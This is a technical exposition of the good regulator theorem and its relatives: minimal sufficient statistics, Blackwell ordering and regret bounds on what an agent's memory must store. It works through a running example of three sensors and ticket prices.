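M(x) = M(x′) if and only if P(S | x) = P(S | x′).

A regulator with minimal storage must merge observations that give equal posteriors, whether or not the set of games is rich. To play optimally when the goals are rich, a regulator must keep observations that give different posteriors separate, however much storage it has. So a regulator that faces all three ticket prices and has unlimited storage might keep the raw readings, and its memory would then be a sufficient statistic for S but not a minimal one. A regulator with minimal storage whose only task is to name the machine's condition would keep the majority vote, which is coarser than the posterior.

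### What "isomorphic" means

Wentworth concludes that M is isomorphic to the posterior, meaning that the values of M correspond one-to-one with the posteriors that can arise from X. As with any minimal sufficient statistic, M can take any format that preserves this correspondence. In the ticket example, the regulator could store the highest price at which it should buy (with one value for "none") instead of a belief about the machine. With the example's three prices, this divides the readings in the same way as the posterior does.

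The proof places no other constraint on M. M need not have separate parts corresponding to parts of the system, or describe how the system works. Wentworth writes that M "definitely has to store exactly the posterior". This is somewhat stronger than the equation above, because M could be an arbitrary label, and only someone who knows the code could get the probability of a fault from it.

He also leaves open how to measure the information in M. If M is a function of X, its entropy H(M) equals its mutual information with X, so the two measures agree. If the regulator could also write random digits into its memory, they would increase the entropy but not the mutual information. Minimising the entropy excludes them, so the equation above holds as stated.

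### The tickets worked out

The optimal strategies for the four posteriors are all different.

| Alarms | Posterior for "faulty" | Price 0.1 | Price 0.5 | Price 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 1 | 0.2 | buy | refuse | refuse |
| 2 | 0.8 | buy | buy | refuse |
| 3 | 0.985 | buy | buy | buy |

A price of 0.1 distinguishes no alarms from one, a price of 0.5 distinguishes one from two, and a price of 0.9 distinguishes two from three. The memory therefore needs four values. If the price were never 0.5, the strategies for one and two alarms would be the same, and the regulator could store them as one value.

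Each reading with no alarms or three alarms has probability 0.26, and each of the other six readings has probability 0.08. Storing the raw readings takes

H(X) = 2 × 0.26 × log₂(1/0.26) + 6 × 0.08 × log₂(1/0.08) = 1.011 + 1.749 = 2.76 bits.

The minimal memory has two values with probability 0.26 and two with probability 0.24, so it takes

H(M) = 2 × 0.26 × log₂(1/0.26) + 2 × 0.24 × log₂(1/0.24) = 1.011 + 0.988 = 2.00 bits.

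The information that this memory carries about the machine is much smaller:

I(S; M) = 1 − [0.52 × h(1/65) + 0.48 × h(0.2)] = 1 − [0.52 × 0.115 + 0.48 × 0.722] = 0.594 bits.

So the regulator has to store 2 bits in order to keep 0.59 bits about the machine. The other 1.4 bits come from the sensors' random errors. Even someone who knew that the machine was faulty could not predict whether one, two or three sensors would raise an alarm. The regulator cannot remove these 1.4 bits, because its observations don't show which alarms are errors, and the number of alarms determines how strong its evidence is.

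The average profit per offer shows what each memory is worth. A regulator that remembers the number of alarms earns

(1/3) × [0.24 × 0.1 + 0.24 × (0.7 + 0.3) + 0.26 × (0.885 + 0.485 + 0.085)] = 0.214.

| What the regulator stores | Entropy of the memory | Average profit per offer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0.133 |
| Majority vote | 1.00 bit | 0.199 |
| Number of alarms | 2.00 bits | 0.214 |
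| All three readings | 2.76 bits | 0.214 |

The majority vote was optimal for naming the machine's condition, but here it leads to two kinds of mistake. After a vote for "sound", the probability of a fault is 0.104, so the regulator buys at 0.1 even when no sensor raised an alarm. After a vote for "faulty", the probability is 0.896, so the regulator refuses to pay 0.9 even when all three sensors raised an alarm. Each mistake costs about 0.085.

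These losses are small. If each bit of storage carried a penalty of more than about 0.015 per offer, storing the majority vote would be better overall than storing the number of alarms. Wentworth's conditions rule out this trade-off, which is a limitation, since a system penalized for using memory would presumably accept some mistakes to save space.

### When the later information is also evidence

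So far Y has determined the game but provided no information about the state. In practice, whatever determines the task is often also evidence about the state. For example, a seller who asks a high price for the ticket may know something about the machine.

If Y depends on X only through S, Bayes' theorem gives the posterior after both rounds:

P(s | x, y) ∝ P(s | x) P(y | s).

The regulator can compute this from the stored posterior and the new evidence, so it still needs nothing else from X. Observations with equal posteriors still call for the same strategy, and a minimal memory still merges them. It is less certain to separate different posteriors, because the richness condition must now compare the best outputs after the regulator accounts for the evidence in Y. This evidence can make the condition hold where it previously failed, or fail where it previously held.

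Suppose an engineer who is always right announces the machine's condition along with the price. The regulator can then make every decision from the announcement alone, so it needs no memory, even though the four posteriors differ and all three prices can occur.

Less reliable evidence can have the opposite effect. Suppose the price is always 0.5, so that remembering the majority vote is enough without further evidence. If a fourth sensor with an accuracy of 0.9 reports along with the offer, its alarm multiplies the odds of a fault by 9 and its silence divides them by 9. With no earlier alarms, the regulator should refuse whatever the fourth sensor reports, and with three it should buy regardless. With one or two, it should follow the fourth sensor. The memory now needs three values instead of two, because the regulator has to know whether to refuse, buy or follow the fourth sensor.

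A more serious problem arises if Y is related to X other than through S. Suppose that one of the three original sensors, picked at random, was disconnected and gave random readings, and that a technician later reveals which one. Before the announcement, all readings with two alarms still have the same posterior, because each sensor is equally likely to be the disconnected one. After it, the regulator should ignore the disconnected sensor. The probability of a fault is then 0.94 if that sensor was the silent one, because the other two both raised alarms, and 0.5 otherwise, because the remaining two disagree. The regulator therefore has to remember which sensor was silent, a detail that the posterior over the machine's condition omits. Including the condition of the sensors in S solves this problem. The posterior over this larger state preserves that detail, so the theorem applies again.

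### The Minimal Map Theorem

The two-stage argument draws on Wentworth's earlier Minimal Map Theorem, which concerns the smallest summary of some data that preserves everything relevant to a given question. A street map of New York is a summary that omits potholes, building facades and street widths, but one can still use it to answer many questions about distances and routes.

Let Q be a yes-or-no question, and let p(x) = P(Q | x) be the probability of "yes" given the data x. The theorem is that p(X) preserves all the information in X about Q, and that you can compute p(X) from any other summary of X that does the same.

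This is essentially the statistical fact that the posterior is a minimal sufficient statistic, expressed in bits. For the first part, the uncertainty about Q after seeing x is h(p(x)), and it is the same for someone who knows only p(x). Averaging over the data gives H(Q | p(X)) = H(Q | X), so I(Q; p(X)) = I(Q; X).

The proof that p(X) is minimal uses the data processing inequality, according to which no processing of the data can increase its information about Q. For any summary f,

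I(Q; f(X)) ≤ I(Q; X).

The two sides are equal only if X provides no further evidence about Q once f(X) is known. In that case P(Q | f(X)) = P(Q | X), so f(X) determines p(X), and the entropy of p(X) cannot exceed that of f(X). *Minimal Maps, Semi-Decisions, and Neural Representations* gives a compact version of the proof, also using the data processing inequality.

In *Public Static*, Wentworth applies the theorem to a class of questions. The minimal summary is then equivalent to the set of their probabilities. If the class has one question for each possible state ("Is the machine faulty?", "Is it sound?"), that set is the posterior P(S | X).

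When the goals are rich and the regulator plays optimally, M must preserve everything that X reveals about S, and minimal storage requires that it preserve nothing more. By the Minimal Map Theorem, M is therefore equivalent to the posterior.

### Is the theorem trivial?

Once the Minimal Map Theorem is proved, little of the two-stage theorem seems left to prove. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, a response to Wentworth's work by a graduate student at the University of Illinois, makes this complaint about regulator theorems and calls the result obviously just a corollary. The student also asked a few people in electrical engineering about the internal model principle, the related theorem in control theory. A teacher who did not recognise the name called the result trivial and suggested that this was probably why nobody knew about it.

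The student adds that a regulator needs to predict only utility to maximise expected utility, though predicting every feature of the outcome would also suffice. Model-free reinforcement learning agents, for example, learn how valuable their options are without learning to predict what the environment will do next. On this view, they are not counterexamples to regulator theorems, because the theorems require a model only of what matters for the score.

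Someone replying to the post fully agrees with the criticism as it applies to the original good regulator theorem, and agrees "at least somewhat" as it applies to "my own version". This is almost certainly Wentworth, since the post is about his version.

The complaint is fair as a description of the proof. The richness condition comes close to assuming what the theorem needs, since it requires different posteriors to call for different strategies. The proof then takes only a few lines to conclude that a memory must distinguish those posteriors.

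However, the Minimal Map Theorem assumes that a summary must lose no information about S, and gives no reason why a regulator should meet that requirement. Many good regulators don't, including the majority vote when the only task is to name the machine's condition. The two-stage theorem gives a reason. If a regulator has many possible tasks, information it discards before the task is revealed may turn out to be needed. Most of the theorem's value lies in identifying when a regulator has to keep all the information about S, and little of it in the mathematics.

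The student's remark about utility is also compatible with the theorem. A ticket buyer could store the expected profit from buying at a price of 0.5 without ever thinking about machines, but this profit is p − 0.5, so it determines p. More generally, the expected utilities of every output in every game determine the best output in each game, and with rich goals those best outputs determine the posterior.

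Wentworth's theorem does not show that real agents face such a variety of games, but one commenter on it suggested why they might. The commenter used "power" to mean the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. An agent estimating how much power an action will bring must therefore estimate how well it could then do at many different games. The commenter wondered whether agents that seek power optimally and minimise the cost of information must therefore model the world. Wentworth expected such a theorem to hold, but neither gave a proof.

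### Neural networks as an example

The same discussion produced a machine-learning interpretation of the theorem. X is the training data, M is the neural network's weights, and Y is a new test input. S is what the network has to predict, R is its answer, and Z measures the answer's accuracy. After training, the network can use the training data only through its weights, just as the regulator can use X only through M.

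The test input determines which game is played, since each new image, for example, is a different question. If the network had to answer just one question, its weights could store only that answer. Because the questions come after training, the weights have to preserve any information from the training data that might help answer any of them.

One commenter inferred that networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build, store and use internal models of their environments. The commenter acknowledged that the richness condition might not hold strictly, and proposed a weaker version in which a network stores information about the aspects of S that have mattered to its performance in training so far. Wentworth considered this outline basically correct, but cautioned that applying the theorem to a particular network requires matching the causal structure carefully, by deciding what counts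 as the system, the regulator, the memory, the two inputs and the outcome. The right choices vary by architecture, though he expected the theorem to apply to most architectures in practical use.

The choice of S shows why the caution is necessary. If S is the correct label of the test image, the image is strong evidence about S, which violates the theorem's assumption that Y carries no such evidence. Letting S be the general relation between images and labels works better, because the test image then mostly selects which part of that relation the network needs. Unlabelled images can still carry some evidence about which labels are likely, and the richness condition must then account for it.

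The requirement of minimal storage fits ordinary training less well. If the training examples are independent draws from the same source, their order carries no information about S, so the posterior and a minimal memory would be the same for every order. Ordinary training usually ends with different weights when the order changes, so the weights preserve some irrelevant details of X. The argument that memory contains nothing beyond the posterior therefore wouldn't apply. The argument that memory must separate different posteriors doesn't depend on minimal storage, so it would still apply to a network that performed optimally on a rich set of test inputs.

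In *Some Existing Selection Theorems*, Wentworth places the result among theorems about which kinds of agent a selection process, such as evolution or training, tends to produce. On this reading, selection for good outcomes and for memories that take up little space produces an agent with an explicit Bayesian model of the world. He notes that the theorem assumes the agent's subsystems already follow the causal diagram, with one part that stores X and another that acts on M and Y. Given that division, the theorem justifies calling the stored part a model, but it does not show that selection will produce an agent with those parts.

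## Which sets of goals force the whole posterior to be kept

The two-stage theorem depends mainly on its richness condition, which says that any two different posteriors require different outputs in at least one game. Wentworth's proof does not show that a set of games meeting this condition exists, but one always does, and it can be small.

### A game that separates any two posteriors

In *Natural Abstraction* (2023), paulom, a user of an online AI alignment research forum, builds a game with two actions, A and B, for any two different posteriors p and q. In state s, the payoff is p(s)/‖p‖ for A and q(s)/‖q‖ for B. Here ‖p‖ = √(Σₛ p(s)²) is the length of p as a vector with one entry for each state, and ‖q‖ is defined the same way.

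Under posterior p, the expected payoff of A is Σₛ p(s)²/‖p‖ = ‖p‖, and the expected payoff of B is Σₛ p(s)q(s)/‖q‖. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

Σₛ p(s) q(s) ≤ ‖p‖ ‖q‖,

with equality only if one list is a multiple of the other. Since both lists sum to 1, that would make them identical. So B pays strictly less than ‖p‖ on average, and A is the only optimal action under p. The same argument with p and q swapped shows that B is the only optimal action under q.

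Dividing the payoffs by the lengths makes A the better action after two alarms and B the better action after three. The posterior for "faulty" and "sound" is (0.8, 0.2) after two alarms and (0.985, 0.015) after three. With the division, the regulator expects 0.825 from A and 0.803 from B after two alarms, and 0.959 from A and 0.985 from B after three. Without it, the regulator would expect 0.68 from A and 0.791 from B after two alarms, so B would be better in both cases.

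When there are only two states, such a game is equivalent to a ticket. Unless one action is at least as good in both states, the choice between two actions depends on whether the probability of a fault exceeds some threshold, which in this game is 0.884. A ticket at any price between 0.8 and 0.985 would separate the two posteriors just as well. Tickets can also separate posteriors over more than two states. If p and q differ, they give different probabilities to some state s, and a ticket on s priced between those two probabilities is worth buying under one posterior but not the other.

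One game for each pair of posteriors is always enough, so n posteriors need at most n(n − 1)/2 games, and often fewer. The four sensor posteriors form six pairs, but three prices separate them all, because each price separates every posterior below it from every posterior above it. Even a single game is enough if it has enough actions. If the regulator has four actions, one for each posterior, with payoffs built in the same way, then each action is the only best one under its own posterior. Statisticians call this payoff the spherical scoring rule, one of several ways to reward honest forecasts. Richness therefore depends on how many distinctions the regulator's decisions test, whether through many games or many actions in one game.

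Better data can produce more posteriors, so a richer set of goals is needed to force the regulator to keep them all apart. Ten sensors of the same kind would produce eleven posteriors, which would require at least ten ticket prices. If the sensors gave continuous readings, there could be infinitely many posteriors. The prices might then have to be dense between 0 and 1, because the regulator could safely merge two posteriors that had no price between them.

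### What a poorer set of goals leaves out

Suppose the ticket price is always either 0.5 or 0.9. The regulator refuses at both prices after no alarms or one alarm, so it can store these two results as the same value. Its memory then has three values, with probabilities 0.5, 0.24 and 0.26. The memory's entropy is 1.50 bits instead of 2.00, and it carries 0.556 bits about the machine instead of 0.594. The regulator still earns as much as it would with all three readings. Its memory doesn't need to distinguish the two low probabilities of a fault, because neither price falls between them.

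Sakcak, Weinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Minimally sufficient structures for information-feedback policies*, prove a general result of this kind for robots with several tasks. A policy for one task sorts the robot's possible histories into groups, with the same action throughout each group. The join of several such groupings is the coarsest grouping that separates any two histories that at least one policy separates. A memory can serve all the policies only if it is at least as fine as this join. In the ticket example, the policy for a price of 0.5 separates {0, 1} alarms from {2, 3}, and the policy for 0.9 separates {0, 1, 2} from {3}. The join is {0, 1}, {2}, {3}, which is the three-value memory above.

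The robot's memory must also be able to update itself from each new observation, and this can require distinctions that are not needed to choose the current action. One of their examples has four cells in a zigzag, with the goal in the last cell and a sensor that detects only the goal. The robot does not know where it starts, but it can always reach the goal by moving right, then up, then right again, stopping when the sensor responds. It makes the same move at the first and third steps, but its memory has to distinguish these steps because what follows is different. Sakcak and colleagues show that the smallest memory for this task corresponds one-to-one with the sets of cells in which the robot might be. The later steps of this task play the same role as Wentworth's later games, because they depend on information that the present action does not use. Not every task requires such information,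 and Sakcak and colleagues stress that a controller has to distinguish actions rather than states of the world.

None of this depends on how often a game comes up. Even if someone offered the ticket at 0.1 only once in a million times, a regulator would still have to keep all four posteriors distinct to be strictly optimal.

### When several actions are equally good

Wentworth assumes a single best output. Without that assumption, outputs can tie, and whether the theorem still holds depends on what counts as a difference in optimal outputs. Suppose the prices are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. After one alarm the posterior is exactly 0.2, so at a price of 0.2 buying and refusing are equally good. After no alarms, only refusing is optimal. The two sets of optimal outputs differ, but a regulator that refuses in both cases still acts optimally and can merge the two posteriors.

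Richness must therefore require that, for any two different posteriors, some game has no output that is optimal under both. If this holds, a regulator that merges two different posteriors will make a mistake in some game, so the theorem holds even with ties. If it fails for some pair, the regulator can merge that pair and still act optimally in every game by using an output that is optimal under both. So this stronger condition is necessary and sufficient for the smallest memory to match the posterior.

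When the condition fails, there may be more than one smallest memory. Suppose a different machine has three parts, exactly one of which is faulty, and each part is equally likely to be the faulty one. A test identifies one of the two sound parts, chosen at random, and the regulator later replaces one part.

| Part the test clears | Probabilities of a fault in parts 1, 2 and 3 | Best parts to replace |
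|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1 or 2 |
| 1 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 2 or 3 |
| 2 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1 or 3 |

Any two of these results share a best replacement, but no replacement is best for all three. The regulator can therefore merge any two results but must keep the third separate. This gives three different memories, each with an entropy of 0.918 bits, compared with 1.585 bits for the full posterior. With any of them, the regulator can replace the faulty part half the time, which is the most the test permits, and nothing in the problem favours one over another.

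Small differences in cost are enough to force the regulator to keep the whole posterior. Suppose part 1 is slightly cheaper to replace than the others in some games, and part 2 is in other games. The regulator should replace the cheapest part unless the test cleared it, so it has to remember the full result, which is whether the test cleared part 1, part 2 or neither.

For any fixed policy, Sakcak and colleagues prove that the smallest memory is unique. The ambiguity comes from the choice between equally good policies, which can also change how much memory the regulator needs. Zhang and Shell (2020), in *Cover Combinatorial Filters and their Minimization Problem (Extended Version)*, describe a drone that can fly or drive around a house. It must fly over the grass outside and the spills in the pantry, it must drive in the bedroom to keep the noise down, and it may do either in the living room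 and kitchen. Its only sensor reports changes in brightness. A controller that flies in both the living room and the kitchen needs at least four memory states, but one that flies in the living room and drives in the kitchen needs only three.

Finding the smallest memory of this kind is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Part of the difficulty is that "can be merged with" is not transitive. State A may be able to merge with B, and B with C, while A and C conflict. The special cases in *A general class of combinatorial filters that can be minimized efficiently* (2022) include the one where the relation is transitive, so the states fall into separate groups. Wentworth's problem is also transitive because he assumes a single best output, so two states can be merged exactly when they call for the same strategy.

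Ties make it hard to find the memory with the fewest values, even when nothing changes over time. Suppose a machine has many parts and every test result leaves two equally likely suspects. Finding the smallest memory then means choosing the fewest parts that include at least one suspect from each result. This is the vertex cover problem, which is also NP-complete.

### Comparing two memories across every goal

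The theorem identifies the best memory when storage is ample and goals are rich, but it does not rank other memories. paulom gives a condition under which one memory is at least as good as another for every goal that depends only on the state S and the action.

The condition ignores how a memory M depends on the details of X, and treats M as a noisy function of S. It uses only the probability of each memory value in each state:

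P(m | s) = Σₓ P(m | x) P(x | s).

To add noise to M is to replace each value m with a value n, drawn at random with probabilities G(n | m) that do not depend on the state. The result is a garbling of M. Memory M is at least as good as memory N for every goal exactly when some choice of G gives

P(n | s) = Σₘ G(n | m) P(m | s)

for every n and s.

The majority vote does not determine the first sensor's reading, so a memory that stores only that reading cannot be computed from one that stores the vote. The vote is still at least as good for every goal that depends on the machine's condition. It is right with probability 0.896, while the first sensor is right with probability 0.8. Reversing the vote at random with probability 0.121 produces a signal that is right with probability 0.8 in either state, just like the sensor.

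One half of the proof works by imitation. If adding noise to M reproduces N's relation to the state, a regulator with M can add that noise and then act as it would with N. In every state, its actions have the same probabilities as with N, so it does equally well in every game.

For the other half, suppose that no amount of noise turns M into N. Consider games whose actions are the possible values of N. A regulator with M can achieve various tables of probabilities P(action | state), and these tables form a closed, bounded, convex set. The table in which the action simply copies N lies outside the set. A hyperplane therefore separates them, which means that there are weights w(a, s) for which the sum

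Σₛ Σₐ w(a, s) P(a | s)

is larger for N's table than for any table in the set. If action a pays w(a, s)/P(s) in state s, this sum is the expected payoff, and a regulator with N does strictly better than any regulator with M.

paulom had not found this result elsewhere, but it is essentially a theorem about statistical experiments that David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, state it for two random variables that carry information about the same S. Taking the two memories as those variables gives paulom's ordering.

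With two states, tickets are again enough. In any game, the best achievable expected payoff is a convex function of the posterior, because it is the maximum of several linear functions. QuantEcon's lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that any such function can be built from payoffs of the form max(p − t, 0), plus a linear part that has the same average for both signals. The payoff max(p − t, 0) is the expected profit of someone who may buy a ticket at price t. So if one memory earns at least as much as another at every ticket price, it does at least as well for every goal that depends on the machine's condition.

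The equivalence needs the full range of goals. Lämmel and Shikhman (2019), in *Shannon's comparison of channels characterized by optimal decision making*, compare signals for restricted sets of goals. One of their examples amounts to a cautious sensor, which raises an alarm for every faulty machine and half of the sound ones, and a balanced sensor, which is right with probability 0.75 in either state. With either sensor, a regulator can name the machine's condition correctly 75% of the time, so the two are equally useful for any goal that gives the same reward for correctly naming either state, even though neither is a garbling of the other. For tickets, the better sensor depends on the price. At a price of 0.1, the regulator earns 0.425 with the cautious sensor and 0.400 with the balanced one. At a price of 0.7, it earns nothing with the cautious sensor and 0.025 with the balanced one.

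One also cannot rank memories by how many bits they carry about S. By the data processing inequality, a memory that is better for every goal carries at least as much information about S, but a memory that carries more information can still be worse for some goals. In an example from Rauh and colleagues, one signal carries 0.656 bits about a state with three possible values and another carries 0.311 bits. In one game, the less informative signal gives an average reward of 1/2 and the more informative one gives 3/8. Much of the extra information concerns a value of the state for which every action gives zero reward.

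### Memories too small to hold every posterior

A memory that keeps the whole posterior is at least as good as any other for every goal. Because the posterior is a sufficient statistic, adding noise to the posterior can reproduce any other memory's joint distribution with S.

A memory with at least two values, but fewer values than there are posteriors, cannot be best for every goal, even among memories no larger than itself. It must sometimes store the same value for two observations with different posteriors. By the separating-game argument, some game with two actions has different best actions for those observations, so a regulator using this memory makes a mistake in that game. A regulator that stored only the best action for that game would make no mistakes and would need just two memory values.

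The ticket example shows the pattern. The table gives the average profit per offer at each price.

| What the regulator stores | Memory values | Price 0.1 | Price 0.5 | Price 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether any sensor raised an alarm | 2 | 0.422 | 0.126 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 2 | 0.400 | 0.198 | 0 |
| Whether all three raised an alarm | 2 | 0.400 | 0.126 | 0.022 |
| None or one, two, or three alarms | 3 | 0.400 | 0.198 | 0.022 |
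| Number of alarms | 4 | 0.422 | 0.198 | 0.022 |

Each two-value memory is optimal at one price but not at another. The three-value memory from the example with two prices is optimal at 0.5 and 0.9, but at 0.1 it yields a lower payoff than a single bit that records whether there was any alarm. That bit carries only 0.293 bits of information about the machine, compared with 0.518 for the majority vote and 0.556 for the three-value memory.

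This negative result depends on allowing every goal definable on states and actions. In many environments, different actions lead to the same outcomes, and agents care only about the outcomes. Goals then have more in common, and *Natural Abstraction* shows that a small memory can be best for all of them. One of its examples works like a vault with two locks, either of which opens it. The first lock has four possible colour codes, and the right one opens it 99% of the time. The second has five possible number codes, and the right one always opens it. All codes are equally likely, and whoever opens the vault may choose any one of several items.

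A memory with four values should record the colour, whichever item the agent wants, because the colour opens the vault 99% of the time. Recording the number in so small a memory would open it at most 80% of the time. A memory with five values should record the number, which always opens the vault. All the agents agree on the best memory at each size, but the two memories share no information because the colour and the number are independent. A larger memory can therefore be better for every goal without containing the information in the smaller one.

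## What memory must distinguish when an agent is only nearly optimal

The two-stage theorem assumes that the regulator plays perfectly and makes a single decision. To play perfectly, the regulator must keep even a distinction that matters in only one ticket offer in a million. Two papers replace perfect play with a limit on regret, which is how far an agent's performance falls short of the best possible, and let the agent observe and act over many steps. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) covers agents that must predict what they will observe after various actions. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) covers agents that do not know which of several environments they are in.

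### Prediction as betting

Nayebi starts with a choice between two actions, L and R, which succeed with probabilities u_L and u_R. The agent may randomise. If it chooses L with probability q, it succeeds with probability

V = q u_L + (1 − q) u_R.

The best possible value, V*, is the larger of u_L and u_R. Nayebi measures regret as the share of V* that the agent gives up, δ = 1 − V/V*.

Let w be the probability that the agent chooses the worse action. If L is the better one, then V = u_L − w(u_L − u_R), and so

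δ = w (u_L − u_R) / u_L.

In a bet on whether an event will happen, one side wins exactly when the other loses, so the two success probabilities add up to 1. Let m, the margin of the bet, be the distance of either probability from 1/2. The better side wins with probability 1/2 + m and the worse side with probability 1/2 − m, which gives

δ = w × 2m / (1/2 + m) = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

Regret is therefore the probability of the wrong bet multiplied by a factor that depends only on the margin.

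In the machine example, the probability of a fault after two alarms is 0.8, so a bet on the machine's condition has a margin of 0.3, and the factor is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. If the regulator's regret on this bet is 0.03, it bets on the wrong side with probability 0.03/0.75 = 0.04. It wins with probability 0.96 × 0.8 + 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.776, which is 97% of the best possible 0.8.

The factor shrinks as a bet approaches even odds. At a margin of 0.01 the factor is only 0.039, so an agent with a regret of 0.03 could choose the worse side 76% of the time. Low regret is weak evidence of how an agent handles such bets, because mistakes on them add little regret.

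Nayebi presents the identity as a case of a standard decomposition in statistical learning theory. The new part is using it to draw conclusions about memory.

### Tests and predictive states

The setting is again a partially observable Markov decision process. A history h lists every observation and action so far. A test T consists of a sequence of actions α and an event W in the observations that follow. Its success probability p_T(h) is the probability that W happens if someone carries out α after history h.

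Suppose the regulator reads the three sensors one at a time, and opening the machine reveals its condition. The test "open the machine and find a fault" succeeds with the posterior probability of a fault, which is 0.8 after two alarms and 0.2 after one. If a working machine develops a fault overnight with probability 0.1, the test "wait overnight, then open the machine and find a fault" succeeds with probability 0.82 after two alarms and 0.28 after one.

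The idea comes from predictive state representations, which model a system through predictions about future observations instead of hidden variables. The predictive state is the list of success probabilities for a family of tests. It can contain less information than the posterior over the hidden state. For example, if a machine can have two kinds of fault that no sequence of actions would tell apart, the posterior distinguishes them but the predictive state does not, and Nayebi's theorems don't require memory to distinguish them.

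Each test also defines a bet. The agent reports L if it expects W to happen and R if it does not. The environment then carries out α regardless of the report, and the agent succeeds if its report was correct.

The agent therefore doesn't choose the actions in the test. Nayebi argues that this loses no generality, because any agent could commit internally to one of two incompatible plans before acting. However, the theorems assume low regret on these bets. An agent that controls a system well may not meet that assumption if its ordinary tasks contain no such choices.

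Earlier, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) showed that one can extract a model of the environment from a capable agent's choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended this result to agents that observe the state only partly. Nayebi instead asks what the agent's memory must keep, whether or not anyone can extract it.

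### A limit on wrong bets

Suppose an evaluator draws a history and a test at random, and the agent's average regret is at most δ̄. Choose a minimum margin γ and let c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). For every bet with a margin of at least γ, the betting identity gives w ≤ δ/c(γ). Averaging over those bets gives Nayebi's first theorem for partially observed environments:

average probability of a wrong bet ≤ δ̄ / (f c(γ)),

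where the average covers only bets with a margin of at least γ, and f is the fraction of draws that produce such bets.

If every bet has a margin of at least γ = 0.3 and the agent's average regret is 0.03, at most 4% of its bets are wrong. If half the bets are coin flips, the limit for the other half rises to 8%. Coin flips add no regret whatever the agent does, so the other bets can have twice the average regret.

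Nayebi also requires the evaluation to include confident bets on both sides. Otherwise, if nearly every machine were sound, an agent that always reported "sound" could have very low regret without predicting anything. The 1970 theorem had the same problem with constant regulators.

Nayebi interprets the theorem as showing that good performance selects for an internal mechanism that predicts test results. The inequality itself limits only how often the agent reports the wrong answer, so it is a claim about behaviour. A second theorem connects this behaviour to memory.

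### The cost of merging histories

Let M = f(h) be the agent's memory after history h, and suppose its bets depend on h only through M. If f(h) = f(h′), the agent bets the same way after both histories, so it reports L on a test T with the same probability q.

Suppose that p_T(h) is at least 1/2 + γ and p_T(h′) is at most 1/2 − γ. The correct report is then L after h and R after h′. The agent is wrong with probability 1 − q after h and q after h′. These probabilities add up to 1 for every q, so the agent's average regret over the two histories is at least c(γ)/2.

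The histories "alarm, silence, alarm" and "silence, silence, alarm" give posterior probabilities of a fault of 0.8 and 0.2. Both end with an alarm, so the agent must remember something about the earlier readings to tell them apart. If it merges them, its regret on the bet about the machine's condition averages 0.75/2 = 0.375 over the two histories, however it bets. For example, always betting on a fault gives a regret of 0 after the first history and 0.75 after the second, while tossing a coin gives 0.375 after each.

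The full theorem averages over many pairs. The evaluator draws two histories with the same last observation and then a test. Let a be the probability that memory merges the two histories and that the test calls for opposite bets, each with a margin of at least γ. The average regret over such pairs is then at least a c(γ)/2, which means that

a ≤ 2δ̄ / c(γ).

With an average regret of 0.03 and γ = 0.3, a is at most 0.08. If the agent has no regret, a is 0, which agrees with Wentworth's argument that an optimal regulator cannot merge observations that require different outputs. Unlike Wentworth's condition, the limit on a depends on how often a distinction matters, so a nearly optimal agent can ignore the one-in-a-million ticket.

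The theorem gives equal weight to the two histories in a pair, but in ordinary use one of them may be much more common. *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* (2026) states an exact formula for the cost of merging, which it presents as a standard identity related to Blackwell's comparison of experiments. Let ℓ(h, r) be the expected loss from output r after history h. The cost is

Σ_m [ min_r Σ_{h in m} P(h) ℓ(h, r) − Σ_{h in m} P(h) min_r ℓ(h, r) ],

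where "h in m" covers the histories that the agent stores as memory value m. The first term is the loss from the best single output for the whole group, and the second is the loss from the best output for each history.

If the history with a posterior of 0.8 is nine times as common as the one with 0.2, an agent that merges them should always bet on a fault. It loses the bet 26% of the time instead of the optimal 20%, and its average regret is 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075, far below 0.375. So an agent can have low regret in ordinary use while merging a rare history with a common one. To rule this out, an evaluation must give rare histories enough weight.

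One can also state the requirement in bits. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) considers a regulator whose response must match a hidden yes-or-no variable, with both values equally likely, and depends on that variable only through the regulator's memory. If the response is wrong with probability e, where e is below 1/2, the memory carries at least 1 − h(e) bits about the variable, where h is the binary entropy function. This is because the response carries at least that much information about the variable, and by the data processing inequality the memory carries no less than the response.

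For the three sensors, the lowest possible error rate is 0.104, which gives a bound of 0.518 bits, exactly the information the majority vote carries. A regulator with an error rate of 0.2 needs only 0.278 bits, which it can get from one sensor. The information that memory must carry therefore falls gradually as the regulator's error rate rises.

Nayebi applies the merging theorem to tasks whose tests fall into separate blocks. The limit applies within each block, but it is weaker for blocks that supply fewer of the tests. With an average regret of 0.03 and γ = 0.3, the limit on a is 0.16 for a block that supplies half the tests and 0.8 for one that supplies a tenth. Nayebi calls the result "informational modularity", but memory need not have separate parts, because a single number could encode the distinctions for every block.

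Similarly, if a hidden regime reverses the best bet on a test, memory must usually differ between regimes. Nayebi compares a lasting variable of this kind to the moods and bodily drives that affect an animal's behaviour across many tasks. He compares only their function and makes no claim about experience. The inequality requires only that what the agent stores depend to some degree on the regime.

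### Even bets and threshold bets

For a bet on the machine's condition, it is enough to remember the majority vote, which merges the posteriors 0.8 and 0.985. Memory therefore does not have to separate every posterior for this bet.

Less reliable tests can separate these two posteriors. Suppose an inspection detects 56% of faults and never reports a fault in a sound machine. It then reports a fault with probability 0.448 after two alarms and 0.551 after three, so the best bet is against a report after two alarms and for one after three. An agent that merges the two histories has an average regret of at least 0.093. A reported fault is more likely than not only if the posterior exceeds 1/(2 × 0.56) = 0.89, so the inspection has much the same effect as offering a ticket at a price of 0.89.

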